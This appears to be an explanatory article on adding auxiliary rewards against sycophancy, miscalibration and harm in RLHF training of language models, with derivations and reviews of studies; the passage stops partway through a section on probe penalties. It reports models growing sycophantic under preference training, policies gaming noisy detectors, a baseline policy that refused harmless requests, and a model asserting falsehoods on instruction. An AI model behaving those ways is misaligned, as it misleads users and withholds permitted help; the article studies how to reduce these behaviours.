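# Auxiliary Rewards for Non-Sycophancy, Calibration and Harm Reduction in Preference Training of Language Models

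## Preference training and auxiliary rewards

In preference training, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer then adjusts the language model to produce more of the kind they picked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers adopted it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open request, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats it as one part of a longer training process that also includes imitation of good answers and training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks an answer against a known correct one.

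The responses people prefer differ in some predictable ways from the ones that serve them. A response can win a comparison because it agrees with the person who asked, sounds confident, or provides something harmful that the person wanted. An auxiliary reward is an extra term in the training signal that targets one of these traits.

### From comparisons to a score

The process starts from a model that already follows instructions. The developer samples two responses to the same prompt, shows them to a labeller and records which one the labeller prefers. Some interfaces collect finer judgements on five- or eight-point scales, but developers commonly reduce these to a binary preference before training. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, used about 33,000 prompts for this step and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. The label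 records only which of the two responses was preferred, so it does not show whether both were wrong.

A reward model turns the comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, *r(x, y)*, for a prompt *x* and a response *y*. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952, links the scores to the labellers' choices:

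$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal scores, the labeller has a 50% chance of picking the first. The chance rises to 73% if the first response scores one point higher and to 95% if it scores three points higher. Training minimises −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all comparisons, so the loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score.

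The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes nothing, and a raw score of 4 means little by itself. Each score also combines everything that influenced the labeller, such as accuracy, tone, length and agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, and that more data does not fix this. A feature that merely accompanies good answers can be indistinguishable from one that makes them good.

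### Training the policy against the score

The policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution π(*y* | *x*) over responses to a prompt. When the reward model's score serves as the main training objective, it is the preference reward. Raising that score without restraint goes badly. Lambert describes the usual pattern: the score keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then declines, and in extreme cases the model repeats itself or switches languages mid-answer. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The objective for each prompt is

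$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where π_ref is the policy as it stood before this stage. The penalty bites hardest when the new policy puts a lot of probability on text that the old one would almost never have produced.

Papers use β in opposite senses. From here on, β multiplies the KL penalty, as it does in Lambert and in Lamparth and colleagues, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) instead multiplies the penalty by 1/β, so a larger β means stronger optimization. We replace β with 1/β when reporting its results below.

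If the policy could take any shape at all, the objective would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by an exponential of its reward, and *Z(x)* rescales the results to sum to one. Dividing the objective by −β gives an equivalent problem, minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − *r*/β. Moving the reward term and *Z(x)* into the logarithm's denominator leaves the KL divergence between π and the distribution above, minus log *Z(x)*, which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the optimal π is that distribution.

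Suppose that, on a prompt where the user is wrong, the starting policy corrects the user 80% of the time and agrees 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response one point above every correcting one. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*, about 2.7, which raises agreement to 40%. Agreement rises to 65% with β = 0.5 and to nearly 100% with β = 0.1. Subtracting one point from the score of each agreeing response restores the original 20% at any β. The next section gives the general condition for this kind of drift.

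The solution also depends on the size of the rewards, not just on how they rank responses. Multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, as Lamparth and colleagues note, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still produce different policies.

In practice, training only approximates the formula. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, samples responses, scores them, and compares each score with the reward predicted by a second network. It then makes the tokens of responses that scored better than predicted more likely, and the tokens of those that scored worse less likely. A clipping rule stops this adjustment once a token's probability has moved too far within one round of updates.

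Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and measures each against its siblings, using the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

for response *i* in a group of *G*. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. The KL penalty usually enters the loss directly and not the reward.

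Best-of-N involves no training; it draws *N* responses from a fixed policy and returns the one with the highest reward. *N* takes the place of β, and a larger *N* selects responses from further into the high-scoring tail. This gives developers an easy way to see which responses a reward favours before they train on it. Direct Preference Optimization, another common method, learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, so it has no explicit score to which a developer could add a term.

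### Adding a reward

With an auxiliary reward, the quantity that PPO, GRPO or best-of-N works on becomes

$$R_{\mathrm{total}}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{main}}(x,y) + \sum_{k} w_k\, a_k(x,y)$$

The main reward may be a preference reward or a verifiable one. Each *a_k* is a score for one trait, and its auxiliary weight *w_k* sets how strongly that score counts. A penalty is a term with a negative weight.

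Published versions differ mostly in what they put into *a_k*. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, adds a weighted sum of about twenty features to a preference reward. Many of the features are a judge model's estimates of the probability that a plain statement about the response is true, such as that it contains a short apology. (A judge model is a language model that grades another's output.) *AutoRule* (2025) has a judge model check a list of rules one at a time and adds the fraction satisfied to the reward model's score, without a tuned weight. To penalize length, Lamparth and colleagues subtract λ times the number of tokens divided by 100. At λ = 4, a response that is 100 tokens longer needs a reward model score four points higher to get the same total reward.

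In GRPO, normalisation can remove the effect of an auxiliary reward's weight. The standard approach, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes it, is to sum the weighted rewards and then normalise the total within the group. If every response in a group gets the same main reward, for example because all of them pass a correctness check, only the auxiliary score determines the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the differences in that score, so a weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1. *GDPO* (2026) instead normalises each reward separately. "Combining several rewards" discusses this and other choices, including how to set the weights.

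An added reward may also make sycophancy worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that the company released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is the company's early diagnosis, not the result of a controlled experiment, but it is plausible because each new reward term reduces the relative weight of the existing ones.

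Developers can go after the same traits by other routes, and the borders are not always sharp.

One option is to change the preference data so that the reward model learns the desired behaviour from examples. Mu and colleagues tried this as a baseline, using experienced annotators and detailed guidelines. The first policy they trained this way refused every request in their evaluation set that it should have answered. The data had too few comparisons in which a refusal of a harmless request was ranked low, and the team had to fix it. An auxiliary reward adds the rule directly to the training signal, so the reward model doesn't have to learn it from comparisons.

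Another approach is to repair the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues define a repair as any operation that reduces the reward's reliance on one feature, measured on a fixed set of responses. Their standard example subtracts the feature, multiplied by its estimated coefficient, from the reward, which has the same form as an auxiliary penalty. But someone repairing a reward model estimates the coefficient from the model's existing bias, whereas the designer of an auxiliary reward sets it to get a certain behaviour from the policy.

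A hard constraint fixes the behaviour and lets the weight follow. Shapira and colleagues ask for the policy closest to the ordinary preference-trained one, subject to the condition that it endorses a user's false belief no more often than the starting policy did. The solution has the same exponential form as before, with *r* replaced by *r* − λ*A*, where *A* is 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 if not. So the constraint turns into an agreement penalty, an amount subtracted when a response endorses a false belief, and the theory supplies its size:

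$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

Here *m₁* and *m₀* are the averages of exp(*r*/β) over the starting policy's agreeing and correcting responses. In the made-up example above, this comes to exactly one point. A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also derives a single λ for all prompts on which the user is wrong. The section on harm also covers constrained training.

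Finally, a developer can correct a model's outputs without retraining the policy. OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and then restored the older model. Many chat products also use separate models to filter requests and responses.

### What each score has to know

**Non-sycophancy.** Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's stated or implied view because the user holds it, even when it is false. For example, a user might write, "What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney, but I'm really not sure." A response that warmly confirms Sydney may please the user, but it is wrong. A model that answers "Sydney" without any hint from the user is ignorant rather than sycophantic. Some authors also use the word for flattery or for emotional validation that contains no factual error.

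A sycophancy score should depend on both whether the response endorses the user's view and whether that view is false. If it ignored whether the view is false, it would penalize agreement with a user who is right just as heavily, and a policy could escape the penalty by contradicting everyone. Shapira and colleagues suggest several ways to detect agreement, including a judge model, a small classifier, or a linear probe on the model's internal activations. Whether the view is true is easy to establish for trivia questions with an answer key, but much harder when the view is only implied, as in a question about why experts lie about climate change.

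**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and how often answers are correct. Of a thousand answers given with 60% confidence, about 600 should be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a policy that always gives 50% confidence and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. Suppose a user asks what year Lisbon's first electric tram ran and how sure the model is. One response gives a year with certainty, and another gives the same year with a 60% chance of being right. A labeller who does not know the answer may well prefer the first. Lambert lists confident-sounding responses that are no more helpful among the typical results of too much optimization.

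A single answer cannot show whether a policy is calibrated, but a reward has to score answers one at a time. The formulas in the section on checkable answers do this using the stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. A verifiable reward already includes correctness, but a preference reward comes from a model that has learned only which response people liked better, so results from one setting do not simply transfer to the other.

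**Harm reduction.** Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour is away until Sunday. How do I get past his door lock without leaving marks?" If only helpfulness counted, the best answer would be clear instructions. Mu and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness judgements gave scores that did not separate good refusals, clumsy refusals and forbidden content on requests a language model should refuse.

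A harm score has to recognise harmful content without penalising answers to harmless requests. "How can I kill a Python process?" is a harmless programming question, and a score based on the word "kill" will train the model to over-refuse, that is, to decline requests it could have answered safely. Mu and colleagues therefore classify the request first. Their policy document distinguishes requests that call for a brief refusal, requests that call for a gentler one (a user who mentions self-harm, for example) and requests the model should simply answer, including borderline tasks such as classifying a hateful text. Saying "I can't help with that" raises the reward in the first group and lowers it in the last. The right classification depends on the written policy rather than an independent answer key, and the paper assumes that the relevant people have already agreed on a policy.

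All three scores also depend on how well the detector works. In the OpenAI work, the judge model's average accuracy on simple yes-or-no statements about a response ranged from 44% for the smallest model, which is worse than chance, to 94% for the largest. Such errors do more harm in training than in a one-off evaluation. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical agreement detector will be noisy, and that a policy optimized against it may learn to exploit its systematic mistakes.

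## Why preference rewards favour agreement

Researchers have long suspected that preference training makes language models more sycophantic. In an ICML 2026 paper, Shapira and colleagues set out an argument for this in steps that can be checked separately. They argue that raters tend to favour responses that agree with the user, that the reward model learns this preference from their choices, and that optimizing against the reward model then makes agreement more common. Any of these steps can fail on a given prompt, and some have stronger evidence than others.

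### Whether raters lean towards agreement

The usual evidence on raters comes from an Anthropic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). It analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the company's public preference dataset. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on those features correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data, so the features seem to capture much of what raters reacted to. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and being truthful also helped, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage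 points.

The same team then tested raters on 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of responses. One response corrected the user with an explanation, and the other, which a preference model had picked as the best of 4,096 attempts, agreed. The raters tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so some of their preference for agreement probably came from being unable to tell which response was right rather than from a wish to be flattered.

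A larger analysis from Meta suggests a narrower lean towards agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each response in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Agreement was "inappropriate" if the response endorsed a claim that needed correction or qualification.

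| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more, minus agrees less | Only the preferred response agrees inappropriately, minus only the other one does |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +0.1 points |

Raters prefer agreeable responses, but often in cases where the user is right. Their preference for inappropriate agreement averages about two points in two datasets and close to zero in the third, but it can be much larger for particular kinds of claim. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but slightly favoured the less agreeable one in Community Alignment.

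Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the lean towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt. Data from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, fit the conjecture for moral claims. But Chatbot Arena also differs from the other datasets in its topics, instructions and raters, so the comparison does not test the conjecture.

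### How the lean reaches the reward model

Take a prompt on which the user is wrong, and divide the possible responses into those that agree (*A* = 1) and those that correct (*A* = 0). The mean reward gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores under the starting policy:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid A=1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid A=0\big]$$

A positive gap means that the reward model favours agreement on average. What raters have to do to produce one depends on mixed pairs, comparisons between an agreeing response *y₁* and a correcting response *y₀*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that the first response wins. The paper therefore averages the raters' log-odds over mixed pairs:

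$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose there is unlimited data and some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choice probabilities exactly. The expected training loss on a pair is then the entropy of the raters' choice plus a KL divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities. The loss is minimised when that divergence is zero on every pair, which means each score difference equals the raters' log-odds. Averaging over mixed pairs gives Δ(*x*) = *B*(*x*), so the reward gap favours agreement exactly when the raters' average log-odds do.

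Real choices rarely fit any set of scores perfectly. For imperfect fits, the paper proves the bound Δ ≥ *B* − ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs and all probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, *B* must exceed 0.22 to guarantee a gap in favour of agreement. If every mixed pair had the same odds, raters would have to choose agreement about 56% of the time to reach that threshold.

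Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without the reward favouring it, because *B* averages log-odds rather than win rates. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the plausible responses contribute log-odds of +0.41 and the absurd ones −4.60, so the weighted average is −0.09 and the correcting responses have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with a majority of any size short of 100%, since log-odds have no lower limit and a few heavy losses can outweigh any number of narrow wins.

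### How optimization amplifies it

The optimal policy from the previous section multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales. Its agreement rate is therefore the starting policy's average of *A* · exp(*r*/β), divided by *Z*, the average of exp(*r*/β) alone. Subtracting the original agreement rate leaves a covariance, taken over the starting policy's responses:

$$P_{\pi^*}(A=1 \mid x) - P_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(A=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big) = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

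Here *p* is the starting agreement rate, and *m₁* and *m₀* are, as before, the averages of exp(*r*/β) over agreeing and correcting responses. Training raises agreement exactly when *m₁* is larger than *m₀*. If the starting policy almost always corrects the user about a fact, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero, so even a biased reward changes the agreement rate very little.

When β is large, optimization is weak and exp(*r*/β) is roughly 1 + *r*/β. The change in agreement is then about *p*(1 − *p*)Δ/β, so it has the same sign as the mean reward gap Δ. Stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest-scoring responses, which can reverse the direction of the change.

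In the made-up example with the absurd responses, agreement falls very slightly at β = 20 but rises at β = 1, from 30% to 37% if the policy started at 30%. It rises because training removes almost all the absurd responses and leaves the plausible ones, which raters liked. So the warning about majorities applies mainly to light training. The pattern reverses if every agreeing response scores 1, while a correction scores 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Agreement then rises at β = 10 and falls at β = 1, where training makes the rare excellent corrections much more common.

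Best-of-N follows a similar rule. If *U* is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response, the change in agreement is *N* times the covariance between *A* and *U*ᴺ⁻¹. With *N* = 16, a response at the 90th percentile is about 3.3 times as likely to be returned as in a single draw, and one at the median is almost never returned. The rule doesn't depend on how well training works, so best-of-N is convenient for experiments.

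### What the tests found

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on trivia and common misconceptions from SycophancyEval, a set of prompts that Sharma and colleagues released. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges a correct one with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the team sampled 64 responses from a model told to support the user and 64 from the same model told to correct the user. Three public reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored every response. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, while the correcting responses scored higher on most prompts. The share favouring agreement was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for "Are you sure?" challenges.

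The team then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-*N* with a different model. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. This is good support for the amplification step, because the team had measured the gap on responses from another model. A public checkpoint trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from, but this is weaker evidence because the team had not trained it against the reward models they measured.

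The 30 to 40% figure deserves some caution. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, and the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging tone as much as the agreement. The paper acknowledges this and does not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also odd choices. One of the paper's three randomly sampled examples asks for the model's favourite colour, where the user's guess can hardly be a false belief.

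Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoid the problem of tone by changing only the user's message. They tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art, on questions where the model ranked the correct answer first when the user gave no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the oldest model favoured it in 63% of cases and the best of the newer models in 24%, but another recent model reached 58%.

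Earlier results from Sharma and colleagues also suggest that one reward model can both increase and reduce sycophancy. They studied the preference model behind Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. It scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions tested. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. Best-of-N sampling against this preference model made answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model came to repeat users' mistakes more often and give more biased feedback on their arguments.

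### How much of the sycophancy comes from preference training

This mechanism explains how preference training can increase sycophancy, but a model can be sycophantic before that training starts. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three open model families on three sycophancy benchmarks after each training stage. After the models were trained to imitate good answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also reports that deference appears before post-training in most of the model lineages it traces, and that post-training then raises or lowers it.

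*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The open model OLMo-3-7B abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues tested the same model family and found a rise only from 60.5% to 63.8% on their own test of changed answers. That test uses four increasingly forceful rebuttals instead of a single challenge, which may explain why the model gave way so often even before preference training.

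The OLMo result also shows that a bias toward agreement can come from sources other than human raters. The preference data contained no overt examples of sycophantic agreement. In half of the data, the preferred responses came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model of the same family, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the log of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. These runs used Direct Preference Optimization, so the trained model learned the bias from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

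### The smallest penalty that prevents the increase

The agreement penalty in the previous section comes from asking for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary preference-trained one, π\*, under the constraint that false agreement must not rise. Closeness has a practical meaning here, as Shapira and colleagues show. For any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

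so the policy closest to π\* is also the one that gives up the least of the original training objective.

To find it, attach a multiplier η ≥ 0 to the constraint and minimise KL(π‖π\*) + η𝔼[*A*]. This is the average of log(π/π\*) + η*A*, and by the same argument as for the original objective, the minimiser is proportional to π\* · exp(−η*A*). With η written as λ/β, this is ordinary preference training with *r* − λ*A* as the reward, and its agreement rate is

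$$\frac{p\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}\,m_1}{p\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

This equals *p* when exp(−λ/β) · *m₁* = *m₀*, which rearranges to the earlier formula, λ = β log(*m₁*/*m₀*). If *m₁* is no larger than *m₀*, training does not raise agreement and the right penalty is zero. The penalty scales down the probability of every agreeing response by the same factor, so it does not change which corrections the policy prefers.

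Suppose the starting policy agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time. Agreeing responses all have a reward of 1.0 and correcting ones 0.5, and the optimization strength is 2, meaning β = 0.5. The weights are then *e*² ≈ 7.39 for agreement and *e* ≈ 2.72 for correction, and the new agreement rate is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 7.39}{0.3 \times 7.39 + 0.7 \times 2.72} \approx 0.54$$

The formula gives a penalty of 0.5 × log(7.39/2.72) = 0.5. Subtracting it makes the two rewards equal, and agreement goes back to 30%.

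Now apply the same penalty where the user is right. The starting policy agrees 70% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing and disagreeing responses equally, so ordinary training would leave the rate alone. The penalty multiplies the weight of agreement by exp(−0.5/0.5) ≈ 0.37, and the rate becomes

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.37}{0.7 \times 0.37 + 0.3} \approx 0.46$$

The policy now contradicts a correct user more often than not, so the training process has to know when the user is wrong.

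### What the penalty leaves unsolved

The penalty reduces sycophancy only to the starting policy's rate. In the worked example, the policy still endorses a false belief three times in ten. This is a serious limitation if Yang and colleagues are right about where sycophancy comes from. In their test of changed answers, undoing the effect of preference training on OLMo 3 would lower the rate only from 63.8% to 60.5%. A developer who wants a rate below the starting policy's needs a penalty larger than the minimal one, and the proof that the minimal penalty sacrifices as little as possible to meet the original constraint does not cover a larger one.

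A single penalty for all prompts guarantees less than a separate penalty for each prompt, because it holds only the average rate of false agreement at its starting level. Sycophancy can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

The detector is a bigger practical problem. Suppose it misses one in five agreeing responses in the worked example, and those keep their full reward of 1.0. Agreement then settles at 37% instead of 30%, and the share of agreeing responses that the detector misses doubles from 20% to 40%, because training favours the ones it misses. Detector accuracy depends on the material. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items. But when they ran three language models as graders on preference data with the same instructions, one flagged 42% of responses as inappropriate agreement and another only 31%.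 Cohen's kappa between graders was between 0.39 and 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Shapira and colleagues describe their penalty as a theoretical mitigation and did not train a model with it, so they have not shown whether it reduces sycophancy while keeping the benefits of preference training. "Rewarding non-sycophancy in practice" discusses the agreement penalties that others have tried.

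### Whether comparisons can give a clean signal at all

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without experiments, goes further and argues that no correction to a preference reward can be enough, because comparisons are the wrong kind of data. A rater who picks the better response weighs accuracy, tone and detail, among other things, and the right balance changes with every user. In Cheng's view, a binary choice loses most of this information but still captures agreement with the user, which is a simple feature, so collecting more comparisons does not help. Cheng proposes instead asking questions such as "What is wrong with this response?", which yield prohibitions that someone can check one at a time. Each new prohibition shrinks the set of permitted responses, and Cheng expects that with enough of them almost anything left will be acceptable. Comparisons would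 remain useful for qualities such as creativity and tone, while prohibitions would cover safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

Comparisons do not inevitably teach sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the part of OLMo's data that came from the two models, training reduced sycophantic agreement from 12% to 0.6%. Swapping the labels is not a good remedy, because it also teaches the policy to prefer a much weaker model's answers, but it shows that comparisons can train against sycophancy. The near-zero lean toward agreement in Community Alignment is further evidence that comparisons need not favour it.

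Some of Cheng's examples are also weaker than they look. Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude, which Anthropic trains partly on written principles, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. But in their tests, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged it, and GPT-4 was the best at resisting users' suggested answers. Cheng also cites Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate "desirable" and "undesirable" labels instead of pairs. Blank and colleagues found that it raised sycophancy at least as much as Direct Preference Optimization did. Training only on wrong answers in mathematics, another of Cheng's examples, relies on a correctness check, so it shows little about what to do when there isn't one.

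An empty response breaks none of the usual prohibitions, so adding more of them doesn't by itself lead to good answers. "Do not endorse a false belief" is also harder to check than Cheng suggests, because the checker has to work out what the user believes and whether it is true. Written rules can also reintroduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and the rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. They then trained a small model on rubrics for 20 values and on rubrics for their opposites. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set and 36.9% with the second. The team had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

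*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models acting as evaluators preferred sycophantic responses about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This complicates a suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that feedback from rules or AI judges could avoid the biases of human raters.

The evidence better supports a milder form of Cheng's objection. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency is systematic and does not simply average out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction in a reward model's internal activations that tracks agreement with the user, they could not reduce false agreement without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing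 other losses. In these reward models, the preference for agreement is mixed up with information needed for scoring. An agreement penalty leaves the reward model unchanged and adds the missing information from outside, as a judgement about whether the user is wrong. This is the kind of negative constraint Cheng recommends, but its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of that judgement.

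## Rewarding non-sycophancy in practice

To reward non-sycophancy, a developer needs a score for how much each response defers to the user. Developers and researchers have used a judge model that reads the response, a probe on the reward model's internal activations, and the sum of several narrower scores. The companies that do this at scale have published before-and-after figures but no controlled comparisons. Academic teams have run these, but on small models and mostly without a preference reward.

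### A judge model's rating

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy on conversations representative of real use and used the scores as a reward signal in training. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a few months after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The system card does not specify whether a model or people did the scoring, but a judge model seems likely because reinforcement learning needs so many scores.

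OpenAI then compared the new models with GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages that could draw out a sycophantic response. GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). The fast model that answers most questions, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 0.040. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was less prevalent with gpt-5-main than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users.

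These are large drops, and the live figures are more convincing because they don't depend on which test messages OpenAI picked. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides this reward. OpenAI gives neither the reward's weight nor results for a GPT-5 trained without it, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop the reward caused. If the same scoring method produced both the reward and the test results, some of the improvement may also reflect a policy that has learned to get high scores from that method.

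Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a similar method in more detail. The company started with about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Anthropic collected the kinds of pushback that led to sycophantic answers, such as criticism of Claude's first assessment or large amounts of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship scenarios around them. In training, Claude writes two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude grades how well each one follows the company's constitution.

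Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 with these scenarios, and it was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and less often across all kinds of guidance. Anthropic made the test hard by having the models continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It acknowledges that, without a counterfactual, it cannot say how much the new training data contributed.

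Later system cards report mixed results. In mid-2026 Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training in general terms, as aimed at the values in the constitution. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It complies more often with system prompt instructions to assert something false when the harm seems low. This pressure comes from the operator's instructions rather than a user's belief, so a reward for resisting users would not necessarily help.

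### A probe inside the reward model

A reward model might represent sycophancy internally even if it gives sycophantic responses higher scores. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tried to detect that representation with a linear probe and use the probe's output as a penalty. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, using learned weights.

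They ran about 400 labelled responses through the reward model and trained the probe to tell the sycophantic ones from the rest. For multiple-choice questions, the probe received the activations at the answer letter; for open-ended ones, it received the average over the whole response. It classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. During training, a logistic function squeezed its output into a probability. The team then removed that function, which left an unbounded score *S* that is positive for sycophantic responses and negative for others. The new reward is

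$$\hat{R}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\, S(x,y)$$

Since *S* can be negative, this can be a bonus or a penalty. A response can keep gaining reward by looking less and less sycophantic, whereas the agreement penalty in the previous section drops to zero as soon as a response stops agreeing.

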